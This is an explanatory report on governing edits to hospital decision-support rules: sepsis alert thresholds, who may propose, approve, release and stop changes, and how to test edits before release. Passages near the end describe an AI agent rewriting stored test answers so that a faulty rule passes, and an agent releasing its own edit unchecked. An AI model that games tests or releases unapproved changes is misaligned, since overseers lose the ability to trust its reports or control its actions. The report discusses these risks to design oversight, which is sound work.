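The rule would miss almost two-thirds of the young patients with sepsis and raise a false alarm for nearly a third of the older patients without sepsis. The obvious remedy is to lower the threshold for young patients and raise it for older ones.

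Lowering the threshold for young patients may be a mistake. Even a score that measured risk perfectly would have lower sensitivity in young patients, because few of them ever reach a high risk. If the hospital lowered their threshold until the sensitivities matched, nurses would be checking young patients while older patients at greater risk triggered no alert. Some people would defend this because a young person has more years of life to lose, and others would call it unfair to older patients. The disagreement is about B, and a more accurate model wouldn't resolve it.

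The case for separate thresholds is stronger if the same score means a different risk in each group. If patients with a score of 25 had a 15% chance of sepsis in one age group and a 5% chance in another, a single threshold would trigger alerts at different levels of risk in the two groups. The team can't detect this from sensitivity and specificity, so it would have to compare how often sepsis followed a given score in each group. That takes a lot of data. With only 54 cases among patients under 34, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 48%.

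How well a score predicts sepsis also varies by hospital unit. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, the AUC for sepsis in the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Most intensive care patients already have abnormal readings, so those readings are less useful for distinguishing the patients who will develop sepsis.

Dutta and colleagues also found that the threshold with the best balance between sensitivity and specificity was 9 for all patients and 18 for those admitted through the emergency department. Choosing this balance involves a value judgement. The usual method, Youden's index, maximises the sum of sensitivity and specificity. By the net benefit formula, this gives the best threshold only if t equals the share of patients with sepsis, which was 2.9% overall and 10% among those admitted through the emergency department.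 A threshold chosen this way would treat one case found as worth about 33 false alarms in the whole population but only 9 among the admitted patients, even if nobody had chosen those weights.

### How many alerts staff can answer

Net benefit weights every false alarm equally, but on a ward the thousandth may do more harm than the first, because the nurses have run out of time or stopped believing the alert.

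Suppose the 10,000 patients in the worked example arrive over 30 days, and the nurses have time to check 40 alerts a day properly. The low threshold produces 61 alerts a day and the high one 26. If the nurses check a random 40 of the 61, they find about 263 of the 400 flagged cases, which is fewer than the 300 they would find with the high threshold. They find more cases with the low threshold only if they can check at least 46 alerts a day.

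The choice of threshold should take staffing into account, since a threshold that works on a weekday may be too low for a night shift with fewer staff. In University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says that even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only so many alerts, and that standards should reflect local constraints.

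The right threshold also depends on who receives the alert, for the same reason. Ostermayer and colleagues suggest testing different thresholds for nurses and doctors. If a nurse can rule out sepsis in two minutes, H is small and a low threshold makes sense. The doctor could then get an alert only at a higher score, or when the nurse asks for help.

A hospital with too few nurses can justify a high alert threshold, but it then misses sepsis more often than other hospitals do. The threshold may well be right for that hospital, but the extra missed cases result from the staff shortage, and the people who set the budget should be told about them.

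### Should each hospital tune its own?

The evidence for local tuning is much stronger for choosing a threshold from local data than for retraining the model on local patients. No single threshold would have caught 60% of cases in each of the four systems that Wong and colleagues studied. The right threshold also depends on staffing and on what people are expected to do when they get the alert, which a vendor can't know.

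Another weakness of defaults is that people like round numbers. Epic recommended a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation of version 2. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* argues that choosing a threshold because it is easy to remember exposes patients to extra risk whenever the best value is different.

The case for retraining is plausible but less certain. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, reports that version 1 did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses, so a model adapted to such patients might do better. But neither of the large 2026 studies compared a retrained model with the original at the same hospital. Tuttle and colleagues found an AUC of 0.86 without retraining, while Dutta and colleagues found 0.89 with retraining at different hospitals. Valan,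 Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested a different sepsis model at four sites and found AUCs between 0.906 and 0.960. Its consistent performance weakens the case for retraining every model, though similar AUCs don't guarantee that the same threshold will suit every site.

Retraining can also make a model repeat a hospital's diagnostic errors. Wong and colleagues used a definition of sepsis that counts only patients for whom someone ordered cultures and antibiotics. If doctors at one hospital tend to overlook sepsis in some group of patients, the missed cases enter the training data as patients without sepsis. Local tests would then count the model as correct when it fails to flag such cases.

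The practical objection to local tuning is that small hospitals lack the patients and staff for it. Epic recommends at least 35,000 visits for retraining version 2. A hospital with 2,000 adult stays a year and sepsis in 3.3% of them would have 66 cases. If a threshold caught 60% of those cases, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 48% to 72%. CDC's *Sepsis Program Activities in Acute Care Hospitals*, a 2022 survey, found that 35% of hospitals with 25 beds or fewer gave the leaders of their sepsis work dedicated time for it, compared with 78% of hospitals with more than 500 beds. Data analysts were also more common in the larger hospitals.

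A small hospital would probably do best to borrow a threshold from hospitals with similar patients and run it silently for a few weeks. A few weeks is too short to measure sensitivity, but long enough to count the alerts and see whether the nurses could answer them. Clinicians can then read the charts of patients whose alerts would appear or disappear at a slightly different threshold. If the firing rate later jumps, as it did in 2020, the hospital should reconsider the threshold even if nobody has edited the rule.

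## Who may propose, approve, release and stop a change

Someone needs the authority to move a threshold or make any other edit. A hospital can assign that authority more safely if it splits it into five powers:

| Power | What the holder may do | Suitable holders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Propose | Ask for a change and give a reason | Anyone who gets the warning, developers, vendors, AI systems |
| Edit | Build the new version in a test copy of the record system | Builders, and AI agents working under them |
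| Approve | Decide that this version may reach patients | A clinical approver and a technical approver |
| Release | Move the approved version into the live system | A builder who didn't write the edit |
| Stop | Switch the rule off or roll it back | A small on-call group, at any hour |

Almost anyone can be allowed to propose a change, because a proposal changes nothing by itself. Proposals are also getting closer to finished products. Josephson (2026), in *AI governance has to follow the work*, reports an Oracle product manager's account of AI helping someone build an application in a day. A nurse who dislikes the sepsis warning might soon propose a working replacement for it.

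Release can still go wrong after the approvers have agreed. If a builder corrects a drug code after the vote and then releases the result, the builder has put a version into use that nobody approved.

### Why the editor needs a second person

A developer might read "exclude patients on chemotherapy" as "don't alert for these patients", as could have happened with the vaccine alert at Vanderbilt. Rechecking the code won't show the developer the mistake, because the code does what they intended. Only someone who has formed their own idea of what the rule should do is likely to notice the misunderstanding. Editors may also want a change to go through because their own department asked for it or because they have spent two weeks on it.

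A second approver adds little if that person doesn't check anything. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the field, warns that a human in the loop is not enough if clinicians can't reliably detect errors or don't have time to question the output. Two approvers who receive the same form may each assume that the other has read it closely, so it helps to give them different questions. The clinical approver can decide whether the patients who would gain or lose a warning should, and the technical approver can check that the software does what the clinical approver thinks it does.

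The clinical approver should also hear from people who receive the alert. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* reports interviews with staff at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The 15 clinicians who respond to the alerts were mostly trainee doctors and advanced practice clinicians, while the four people from the governance groups were pharmacists and nurses. One of the 15 said of the sepsis flag, "I don't think I've ever caught new sepsis because of it." The sample is too small to show how the two groups differ in general, but an approver who never sees that flag would have to ask to learn about that clinician's experience.

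If a small hospital has only one builder, a builder at a partner hospital or an analyst at the vendor could do the technical check. This takes longer, but it is much safer than letting the hospital's own builder approve their own work.

### Four tiers of change

If every edit went through the same review, a committee would spend much of its time on spelling corrections and less on changes of logic. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends a named clinical owner for each tool, an oversight body from several professions, and reassessment in proportion to the change. The scheme below combines such advice with evidence on how edits go wrong. It is not a published standard, and the evidence for it is indirect.

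| Change | Clinical approver | Technical approver | Evidence before release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wording that leaves the advice the same | The rule's clinical owner | A second builder | A test patient's screen, read by someone who gets the alert |
| Threshold move within a pre-agreed range | The rule's clinical owner | A data analyst or second builder | A replay showing which patients gain or lose an alert, and the expected number of alerts a day |
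| Logic, inputs, timing or audience | A committee that includes the affected departments | A senior informatician who did not build the edit | Replay, regression cases, shadow running and a clinician's review of charts whose output changes |
| Purpose | The hospital-wide committee, with safety and legal staff | The heads of data science and clinical systems | Everything required for a new rule, including accuracy on local patients and a monitored first release |

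A threshold move outside the agreed range belongs in the third tier, and so does a retrained model.

An edit's tier depends on its effect on patients, not on how many words it changes. Replacing "call a doctor" with "start antibiotics" is more than a wording change because it recommends a different action. In a tool like Penda's AI Consult, the prompt partly determines which visits turn red, so rewording it is a logic change.

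Timing is in the third tier because it can matter as much as content. Vanderbilt introduced an advisory recommending iron for pregnant patients with anaemia, and iron prescribing rose by 18%. The team then moved the advisory to the point when clinicians review test results and are more likely to act. The Vanderbilt Clinical Informatics Center's *VCLIC Annual Report 2024-2025* credits the new timing with a 32% increase. The report doesn't describe a comparison group, so other changes may have contributed.

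The editor shouldn't choose the tier alone, because a lower tier means less work and a faster release. A second builder can confirm the choice in a minute or two for most edits. If the two disagree, the higher tier should apply.

### Vanderbilt's builders and its alert clean-up

Vanderbilt lets many practising clinicians make changes in Epic. Its physician builders train to create alerts, order sets and note templates, and they work from their own departments alongside the hospital's IT analysts. In 2024–25 the programme had 97 builders, 16 of them new, who completed 455 projects. Only some of those projects would have been edits to decision rules.

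A builder who treats patients is more likely than an analyst to know when an alert arrives too late. But the same builder may improve an alert for one department while making it worse for another, so some central review is necessary. Liu and colleagues report that Vanderbilt holds monthly governance meetings about alerts with low acceptance rates. Reviewers at these meetings can find alerts that annoy people, but are less likely to find alerts that fail to fire.

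In 2020, Vanderbilt also ran a clean-up of alerts called Clickbusters, which used game elements to encourage clinicians to take part. Participants followed a ten-step process for each alert. They studied the alert's data and the clinical evidence, discussed possible improvements with the people affected, made the change in a test environment, and tested and evaluated it. The hospital archived the whole process.

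*Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) describes two three-month rounds of alert review at Vanderbilt, which started with 419 alerts that fired 488,425 times a week. Participants reviewed 84 of them, and weekly firings fell by more than 70,000, or about 15%.

That is a substantial reduction, but it is a poor measure of how many interruptions the programme prevented, because only 42,982 of the original weekly firings, about 9%, interrupted anyone. McCoy and colleagues also compared firing rates before and after the programme without a control group, in a year when the pandemic changed who came to hospital. A lower firing rate does not show that patients received better care, either.

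AI-generated rules could create more work than this arrangement can handle. If each of the 1,727 suggestions from Vanderbilt's alert log took as much work as an average builder project, all 97 builders would need almost four years to finish them. Most suggestions would probably take less, but the hospital would still have to decide which ones builders should work on.

One approach is to let people write what they like and review only what comes into wide use. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes Scout, a tool with which clinicians search and summarise patient records. Users ran 752 different saved tasks 15,322 times in total, and only two had passed central review for use across the health system. The study recommends letting users write tasks freely, with thorough logging, and reviewing tasks more closely the more widely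 they are used.

That seems reasonable for a search that a doctor chooses to run and can check against the record. A sepsis warning reaches every nurse on the ward, whether or not they asked for it, so by the same principle it needs review before release. The study also followed Scout for only 29 days after opening it to the whole system, a short time to discover rare harms.

### Duke's checkpoints

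*A framework for the oversight and local deployment* (Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues, 2022) describes how Duke Health, a hospital system in North Carolina, controls its algorithms in stages. Developers first test a model on past patients, then run it in shadow mode, and then measure its effect in limited clinical use. Only after these stages can the model go into general use. The team must pass a checkpoint before moving to each new stage.

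Duke's oversight committee keeps an inventory of the algorithms. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* reports that the inventory covered 52 models when the framework was published. The committee's two chairs are the medical school's vice dean for data science and the chief quality officer of the hospital system's technology division. The chairs of its regulatory, evaluation and implementation groups are also members, according to Duke AI Health's *The ABCDS Oversight Committee*.

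A change can bring a model back to the committee. In one of its checkpoint forms, the *ABCDS Oversight Fast Track Evaluation of Real World Readiness* (2024), Duke asks for documentation of changes to a model's inputs, interface or recommended thresholds, or to the decisions it supports, because they may affect which regulations apply. The upper three tiers cover nearly the same changes. On the same form, Duke also asks for a fact sheet with instructions for the model's users.

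The 52 models are evidence that a large hospital system can run such a process, but not that the checkpoints prevented harm. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* describes another health system that uses a shortened process to admit applications older than its framework. A shortened process is practical because few hospitals could review everything at once, but the oldest rules may well be the ones whose original reasons nobody remembers.

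### Clinicians often leave after launch

Every later edit needs a clinical approver who still keeps track of the rule. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to continue their oversight. Yesil does not name the review, so the finding is hard to check, and some hospitals may have had such a mechanism without describing it.

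Other evidence suggests that follow-up is often weak. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review focused on the United States, reports that 47.4% of hospitals did not assess the accuracy of their AI tools. However, *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a working system that combines live feedback from clinicians with technical monitoring, and adds that such working examples are rare.

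*Healthcare AI Governance Needs Post-Launch Control* recommends a named owner for each AI tool and a visible way for clinicians to raise concerns. Naming an owner takes little effort. The hospital should also name a successor when the owner changes jobs, or the lower two tiers will have no clinical approver.

### The alert a drug company paid for

Separate approvers offer less protection if someone has paid to influence a proposal before they see it. Practice Fusion, which supplied an online record system to doctors' offices, admitted that it had taken kickbacks from an opioid maker in return for using its software to influence what doctors prescribed. In January 2020, the US Justice Department announced that the company would pay $145 million to resolve criminal and civil investigations.

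According to the department, Practice Fusion had asked the opioid maker for nearly $1 million to create an alert about pain. Purdue Pharma, which makes OxyContin, pleaded guilty later in 2020 to charges that included paying Practice Fusion to promote its long-acting opioids. The alert appeared about 230 million times between 2016 and 2019, according to court documents.

Practice Fusion had similar arrangements with other drug companies. The department alleged that sponsors helped choose the guidelines behind an alert, set the criteria for when it appeared, and in some cases drafted its wording. The alerts did not always reflect accepted medical standards. In discussions with drug companies, Practice Fusion promoted the extra sales the alerts would bring.

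Many conflict-of-interest policies ask committee members to declare their own income from drug companies. That would not have been enough here, because the money went to the company that built and released the alert. An adequate policy would have required that company to declare who paid for the proposal and who chose the guidelines and criteria. It would also have barred anyone who negotiated the payment from editing or approving the alert.

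An approver who read only the finished alert might have missed the sponsor's conflict of interest, because a reminder to assess a patient's pain looks like good care. The approver could have learned more by comparing the alert with guidelines the sponsor had not selected, and by asking which products would sell better if the alert worked as intended. To address this conflict, the agreement that let Practice Fusion avoid prosecution required an independent organisation to approve sponsored alerts before release.

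A hospital that takes rules from a vendor needs its own approver for the same reason. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* argues that the hospital remains responsible for authorising a vendor's updates locally and should keep its own record of the version in use.

A sponsor could also influence an AI-generated rule by choosing the guidelines in the language model's prompt, even if it wrote none of the proposal itself. The declaration should therefore list the documents in the prompt and who selected them.

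### How long a safety fix should wait

Critics of committees point out that a fault keeps harming patients while the fix waits for a meeting. In the previous section's example, the warning detected 400 sepsis cases in 30 days at the low threshold. Suppose a faulty drug list silences the warning for 5% of them, or 20 patients a month. If the committee meets monthly, a fix waits 15 days on average, during which about 10 patients with sepsis get no warning.

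Defenders of committees reply that a hurried repair can do more harm than the original fault. If a builder silenced the whole rule by mistake, about 13 patients a day would lose a correct warning, so one day of the bad repair would do more harm than the 15 days of waiting.

Both arguments are sound, so a hospital needs a fast route with narrow limits, such as an emergency edit. A clinician and a builder on call can agree to release the edit without the committee, but only to switch the rule off, roll it back or make the smallest change that removes the danger. The committee then reviews the edit within a few days. If the committee is late, a named executive should decide on the edit. It should not expire automatically, because that would bring the fault back.

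Staff may start to use the emergency route for ordinary edits because it is quicker. The committee can watch for this by tracking the share of edits made through that route. If it is a third, either the normal route is too slow or people are avoiding it.

The other fast route is a pre-agreed range. The committee decides once, in advance, which trade-offs are acceptable, and the rule's owner can then adjust the threshold within those limits. For the sepsis rule, the committee might let the owner move the threshold as long as a replay still finds at least 60% of cases and nurses get no more than 40 alerts a day. Limits on results work better than a range of scores because they keep the same meaning when the patients or the model change.

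The limits must also stay fixed while the rule changes. If each new version of a model only had to come within 0.01 of the previous version's AUC, ten updates could lower the AUC by 0.1 without any of them failing the check. *AEGIS*, a system for governing updates to medical AI, avoids this by comparing every update with a fixed reference as well as a minimum standard. It sorts updates into approval, conditional approval, clinical review and rejection. In a test on sepsis models, the sixth version received only conditional approval because of drift between sites, and the seventh went to clinical review because its performance had fallen below the reference.

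### Switching a rule off

Stopping a rule should take fewer people than releasing one, because stopping it usually returns patients to the care they had before. The University of Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts early in the pandemic. Stopping a rule also has risks. If the San Diego warning did save lives, switching it off by mistake could lead to deaths.

The hospital can make a rule easier to stop than to restart. Any clinician can disregard a warning for their own patient and report it. One person from the on-call group can suspend the rule for everyone, but restarting it requires the usual approval. The on-call person needs to know what will replace the rule, which could be the previous version or a routine check by nurses.

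It is best to settle who can stop a rule, and how, before launch. Bruce (2026) reports in *The AI 'kill switch' is becoming a design requirement at health systems* that Parkview Health and other organisations now design the off switch before an AI tool goes live. Builders can then find out what else depends on the rule. For example, if doctors get a sepsis alert only after a nurse has answered an earlier one, suspending the nurse's alert also silences the doctors' alert.

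The reason for stopping a rule matters too, because a hospital that grouped all removals together could make its failures look routine. The health system that admits older applications through a shortened process reported two retirements, which it defines as removals of applications that are no longer necessary. It treats removal for errors or poor performance separately.

### Who answers for harm

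If a rule harms a patient, the doctor at the bedside is the easiest person to blame. In an issue brief in late October 2026, the American Medical Association, which represents doctors, argued that doctors should not have to protect patients from harm by AI when much of the technology's development and deployment is outside their control. The brief gives distinct responsibilities to doctors, AI developers and the organisations that deploy AI (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

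The framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, as Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. In such a clause, one party agrees to cover the other's losses if a patient sues. A vendor could use one to make a hospital pay for the vendor's own faulty edit, even if the hospital had no means of finding the fault.

The AMA has an obvious interest in limiting doctors' liability, but its point about control is strong. Suppose a vendor's drug list wrongly counts eye drops as treatment, the hospital's approvers miss it, and no sepsis warning appears. The vendor could have corrected the list and the hospital could have tested the rule, but the nurse and the doctor had no sign that anything was wrong. If the warning had appeared and the doctor had ignored it without good reason, the doctor would bear much more of the responsibility.

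The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license American doctors, had earlier published principles for the use of AI that put more of the burden on doctors. Jesse Ehrenfeld of the AMA told Law360 that these would make the doctor solely liable for harm, whereas the AMA favoured shared liability. Glenn Cohen, a health law professor at Harvard, was surprised by the emphasis on doctors. He suggested that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy or implement AI poorly, and also pointed to developers.

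By mid-November 2026, doctors were asking for a shield from liability for AI mistakes (Bettelheim, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, 2026). A shield that only removed the doctor's liability could leave an injured patient with nobody to hold responsible. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) uses the term "accountability vacuum" for gaps in how organisations assign and carry out responsibilities, which can exist even where the law applies. A hospital can narrow these gaps by recording who held each of the five powers for every edit. However, the AMA's framework is a proposal, and a court may divide liability differently.

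### Whether an AI agent may release its own edit

An agent could find a fault, write the repair, test it and release it before anyone had read the report. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) offers a scale for such authority. At level A2, software prepares an action and a person authorises each case. At A3, the software acts within set limits without asking each time. The scale is for clinical tasks such as preparing orders, but it also fits the release of an edit. The case for asking a person first is stronger for an edit, because an order affects one patient while an edit can affect everyone the rule covers.

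An agent that wrote an edit, chose the tests and released the result would hold three of the five powers, and passing the tests would not make that safe. A rule that treated the lowest coma scores as only moderately dangerous would have passed any test on the Boston intensive care data, because the test data would have contained the same miscoded scores. Clinicians exposed the fault because their judgement did not come from that data.

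The best candidate for automatic release is a change to a threshold within a range agreed in advance, because a committee has already accepted the consequences and a named owner can answer for them. Even then, separate software that the agent can't alter should check the limits and release the change, and the owner should hear about it immediately. Liu and Liu's examples illustrate how to classify such arrangements but don't establish that any of them is safe, so a hospital that tried automatic release would be running an experiment. It would also gain little, since a threshold change can usually wait until morning.

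A person should approve any change to a rule's logic, inputs or purpose before it takes effect. The same applies to wording changes that look harmless, because one ambiguous verb can reverse a clinician's understanding of a warning.

Letting an agent stop a rule is easier to justify, for example when the rule's firing rate suddenly triples. Liu and Liu also propose suspending automated actions when the conditions that made them safe no longer hold. The agent should page the on-call staff at the same time, because nurses who see no sepsis warnings overnight can't tell whether the warning is suspended or no patient has sepsis.

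## Testing an edited rule before it reaches patients

An edit can fail because the software doesn't do what the clinicians meant, or because they meant the wrong thing. No single test catches both, so a team usually runs several, starting with the one that takes the least effort. Charna Albert reports in the magazine *CAP Today* that 93% of the chief medical information officers in one survey had seen decision support malfunction at their institutions. The most common causes arose while the rule was being designed and built, when testing can still find them.

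### Does the software do what the clinicians meant?

One example in Albert's article is a rule meant for any patient on heparin, a blood thinner. The designer had listed only unfractionated heparin, one form of the drug. A tester who tried the rule on a patient taking that form would have seen it work as intended.

Clinicians can find such gaps by inventing patients and writing down the correct output for each, before they see the code. Suppose a builder has just edited the sepsis rule so that it ignores antibiotics that don't reach the bloodstream. The clinicians might write these cases, all of them adults in hospital:

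| Patient | Risk score | Latest antibiotic order | Correct output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 24 | None | No warning |
| 2 | 25 | None | Warning |
| 3 | 25 | Into a vein, 23 hours ago | No warning |
| 4 | 25 | Into a vein, 25 hours ago | Warning |
| 5 | 25 | Eye drops, 2 hours ago | Warning |
| 6 | 25 | Vancomycin by mouth, 2 hours ago | Warning |
| 7 | Missing | None | Clinicians must decide |

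Several of these patients are close to a limit because a builder can easily write "above 25" instead of "25 or higher". *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* (Rimac, Vlašić Tanasković and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends that Croatian laboratories test software that releases results automatically with values above, below and exactly at every limit, as well as absurd values and missing results. Patient 7 matters because some software treats a missing score as zero, which would make a patient with no score look healthy.

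This check can't show that the rule is medically sound, and clinicians who forget a group of patients won't invent a test patient from that group. *Applying an Empirical Taxonomy to Alert Malfunctions in a Pragmatic Trial* describes eight malfunctions in a blood-pressure warning for people with kidney disease. Most came from errors in the idea behind the rule or in how the team built it. The team traced the causes mainly through clinicians' feedback and chart review, so it needed evidence from real patients' care to understand what had gone wrong.

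### Regression cases

The team can keep the invented patients as regression cases and re-run them after every edit, along with cases from real patients for whom the rule once failed. If a builder later reorganises the drug list and accidentally restores the eye-drop fault, re-running patient 5 will reveal the fault within seconds.

Regression cases catch only faults someone has already thought of. As with cornerstone cases, the team should also add some typical patients, ideally from each ward.

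Only the clinical approver should be able to change the stored answers. Otherwise a builder, or an AI agent instructed to make every test pass, could change them to fit a faulty rule. If the committee raises the threshold to 35, patient 2 should no longer get a warning, and the approver has to update the answer.

### Replaying the sepsis rule

A replay covers thousands of ordinary patients whom nobody chose for the purpose. Suppose the hospital wants to raise the sepsis threshold from 25 to 35, and that these are the low and high thresholds in the earlier example of 10,000 patients. The software runs both versions on those patients and lists everyone whose output changes. Nobody gains a warning, and 1,050 patients lose one:

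| Ward | Patients | Lose the warning | Had sepsis, among those who lose it | Sepsis cases found at 25 | Sepsis cases found at 35 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General medicine | 5,000 | 600 | 40 (7%) | 220 of 280 | 180 of 280 |
| Surgery | 4,000 | 370 | 24 (6%) | 126 of 160 | 102 of 160 |
| Cancer | 1,000 | 80 | 36 (45%) | 54 of 60 | 18 of 60 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,050 | 100 (9.5%) | 400 of 500 | 300 of 500 |

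Overall accuracy, the share of patients for whom the rule gives the right output, rises from 85% to 93%. Based on the earlier arithmetic, the edit also looks only just worthwhile if the hospital acts when risk reaches 10%.

The edit would be dangerous on the cancer ward, where the rule would find 30% of sepsis cases instead of 90%. Nearly half of the patients who lose the warning there had sepsis. This could happen because chemotherapy can suppress the usual signs of infection, leaving a very ill patient with only a moderate score.

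Reporting accuracy separately for each ward would not reveal the problem, because accuracy counts a missed case and a false alarm equally. On the cancer ward, the edited rule gives 44 fewer false alarms but misses 36 more cases, so its accuracy rises slightly. Approvers need the number of patients with sepsis who would no longer trigger a warning, broken down by ward and by characteristics such as age and sex. In this example, they could keep the threshold at 25 on the cancer ward and raise it elsewhere.

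Clinicians then read charts. Reading all 1,050 would take almost 90 hours at five minutes each, so they might read all 100 from patients with sepsis and a random sample of the rest. For patients with sepsis, they check whether staff had already recognised the infection when the old warning appeared. In the other charts, they look for signs of sepsis, because the definition used in the replay will miss some cases.

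Some patients still get a warning under the edited rule, but later than before. The table doesn't show them, so the team needs a separate list of delays. The replay must also use the record as it stood at each moment. If a blood result arrived at three o'clock, the replay must not use it to trigger a warning at one.

Some hospitals cannot run a replay because they lack a searchable store of past records. Wright, Ash and colleagues (2018) met the same obstacle in *Best practices for preventing malfunctions in rule-based clinical decision support alerts*, which used the Delphi method. In this method, a panel of experts works towards agreement over several rounds. The researchers began with 72 practices from the literature, interviews and earlier research. In the first round, 28 experts narrowed the list to 47, and in the second, 25 experts reached a consensus on how important and feasible each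 practice was.

Testing is one of seven categories on the final list, along with knowledge management, design, building, deployment, monitoring and feedback, and people and governance. Wright and colleagues call the 47 practices an ideal that not everyone can reach, and the most robust ones require a data warehouse. The study records what experts believe works and didn't measure whether hospitals that follow the list have fewer malfunctions. The experts also brought up the vendor's share of the responsibility, and a small hospital could reasonably ask its vendor to run the replay.

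### What 300 clean charts can show

If clinicians read 300 randomly chosen charts from patients for whom the edit changed the rule's output, and find no one the edit would have harmed, the true rate of harm among such patients could still be as high as 1%.

If the true rate is p, the chance that n random charts are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, set this chance to 5%:

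(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If a review of n charts finds no harm, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the rate of harm is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. The rate could still be as high as 10% after 30 charts with no harm, 1% after 300, and 0.1% after 3,000. If an edit changes the output for 12,000 patients a year, a 1% rate means harm to 120 of them.

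Drug researchers use the same rule for side effects that nobody in a trial experienced. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against concluding from zero events that a drug doesn't cause the effect, and recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. The same question applies to chart review, because the calculation assumes that the reader would recognise harm.

The rule also works for subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out. If only 30 of the 300 charts came from the cancer ward, the limit for that ward is 10%. A team that worries about one group should therefore read extra charts from it.

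One harmful case among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. If the team then corrects the rule, it needs a fresh sample, because re-reading the same charts would mostly confirm that the correction fixed the known case.

### When the old rule has changed the data

A replay can give the wrong answer if the old rule influenced how staff treated the patients. Suppose 100 patients have scores between 25 and 35, and 20 of them would develop sepsis without a warning. The warning appears, doctors treat the infections early, and 12 of the 20 never develop sepsis. The records now contain 8 cases among 100 warnings.

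A developer who replays the rule on the hospital's own records would estimate the risk in this range at 8%, below the hospital's limit of 10%, and raise the threshold. The warning would then stop appearing for these patients, and their risk would return to 20%. The more effective a warning is, the more the records understate the risk without it.

Retraining a risk score on recent patients causes the same problem. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) gives the example of EuroSCORE2, a risk score for heart patients. A new version trained on current data would estimate a patient's risk after a doctor had seen the old score and perhaps acted on it. The suggested remedy is a hold-out set, a group of patients whom doctors treat without the score. These patients may lose a benefit, which raises ethical questions. Using records from before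 the rule's launch avoids withholding the score from anyone, but those records go out of date.

Sometimes the outcome is missing. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) uses Stanford records to simulate models that flag laboratory tests with predictable results. If a doctor cancels a flagged test, nobody learns whether the result would have matched the prediction, so the model's mistakes can be missing from the data used to check it.

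A model can stay accurate after release and still harm patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre with a therapy that has serious side effects. A model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so the centre stops giving them the therapy. But these are the patients the therapy helps, so they now die even earlier, and the model still predicts well which patients will die sooner.

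### Shadow running

Shadow running tests the new version on live data, which can differ from stored records. A blood result may reach the record system hours late, or a drug code may have changed last month. The team also learns how many warnings a day to expect. Two weeks is a sensible minimum because it covers every day of the week twice.

Shadow running can't show how staff will respond, or whether the warning will reach them at a useful moment. It also can't reproduce a mute period that depends on the nurse's answer, like the one in the San Diego warning.

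Raising a threshold also makes the shadow run harder to interpret, because nurses still get the old warnings. By the time a patient's score reaches 35, the warning at 25 may already have led a doctor to order antibiotics. The new version then doesn't fire, because it requires that nobody has ordered any. The count of warnings will be too low, and the hospital can't learn whether a warning at 35 would have come soon enough.

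### Limited release with a way back

To learn whether an edited rule gets antibiotics to patients with sepsis sooner, the hospital has to let some nurses rely on it. It can start with a few wards while the rest keep the old version. Choosing those wards at random allows a fair comparison of the two versions. It also reduces the problem of records that the old rule has shaped.

Before it sees any data, the team should write down what would make it roll back the edit, because people who have worked on an edit for weeks can easily find a reason to wait for more data. For the raised threshold, one condition might be that patients get antibiotics more than 30 minutes later than on the comparison wards. Another might be a death from sepsis in a patient the old version would have flagged.

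*Leveraging 10 Days of Alert Malfunction* (2026) shows that a release can go badly even after a committee has approved it. An interrupting alert fired 1,866 times in five days, and clinicians dismissed 91% of the firings. The organisation removed the alert within ten days and found gaps in its testing, committee reviews, monitoring and involvement of users. The alert fired an average of 373 times a day, so an agreed daily limit could probably have triggered a rollback on the first day.

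Limited release catches common failures like this one much better than rare harms. If 60 patients on the first wards lose a warning and none is harmed, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 5%, by the rule of three.

### Tests written by the AI that wrote the rule

An AI agent can write hundreds of test patients in minutes, but if it also wrote the rule, its tests can contain the same mistake. Suppose the agent wrongly counts eye drops as antibiotic treatment. It writes a rule that gives patient 5 no warning, then a test that marks "no warning" as the correct output for patient 5. The rule passes, and adding more tests with the same mistake would not reveal the error.

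It is safer for the AI to suggest test patients, especially those with odd combinations of characteristics that people might not think of, and for clinicians to supply the correct output for each without seeing the rule.

Synthetic patients can't fully replace real ones, though. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* reports a blinded test in which clinicians judged whether cases were real or synthetic. They recognised synthetic cases in 95 of 110 judgements, but they also mistook real cases for synthetic ones in 218 of 597. The synthetic conversations were too tidy, and some cases included drugs that don't exist.

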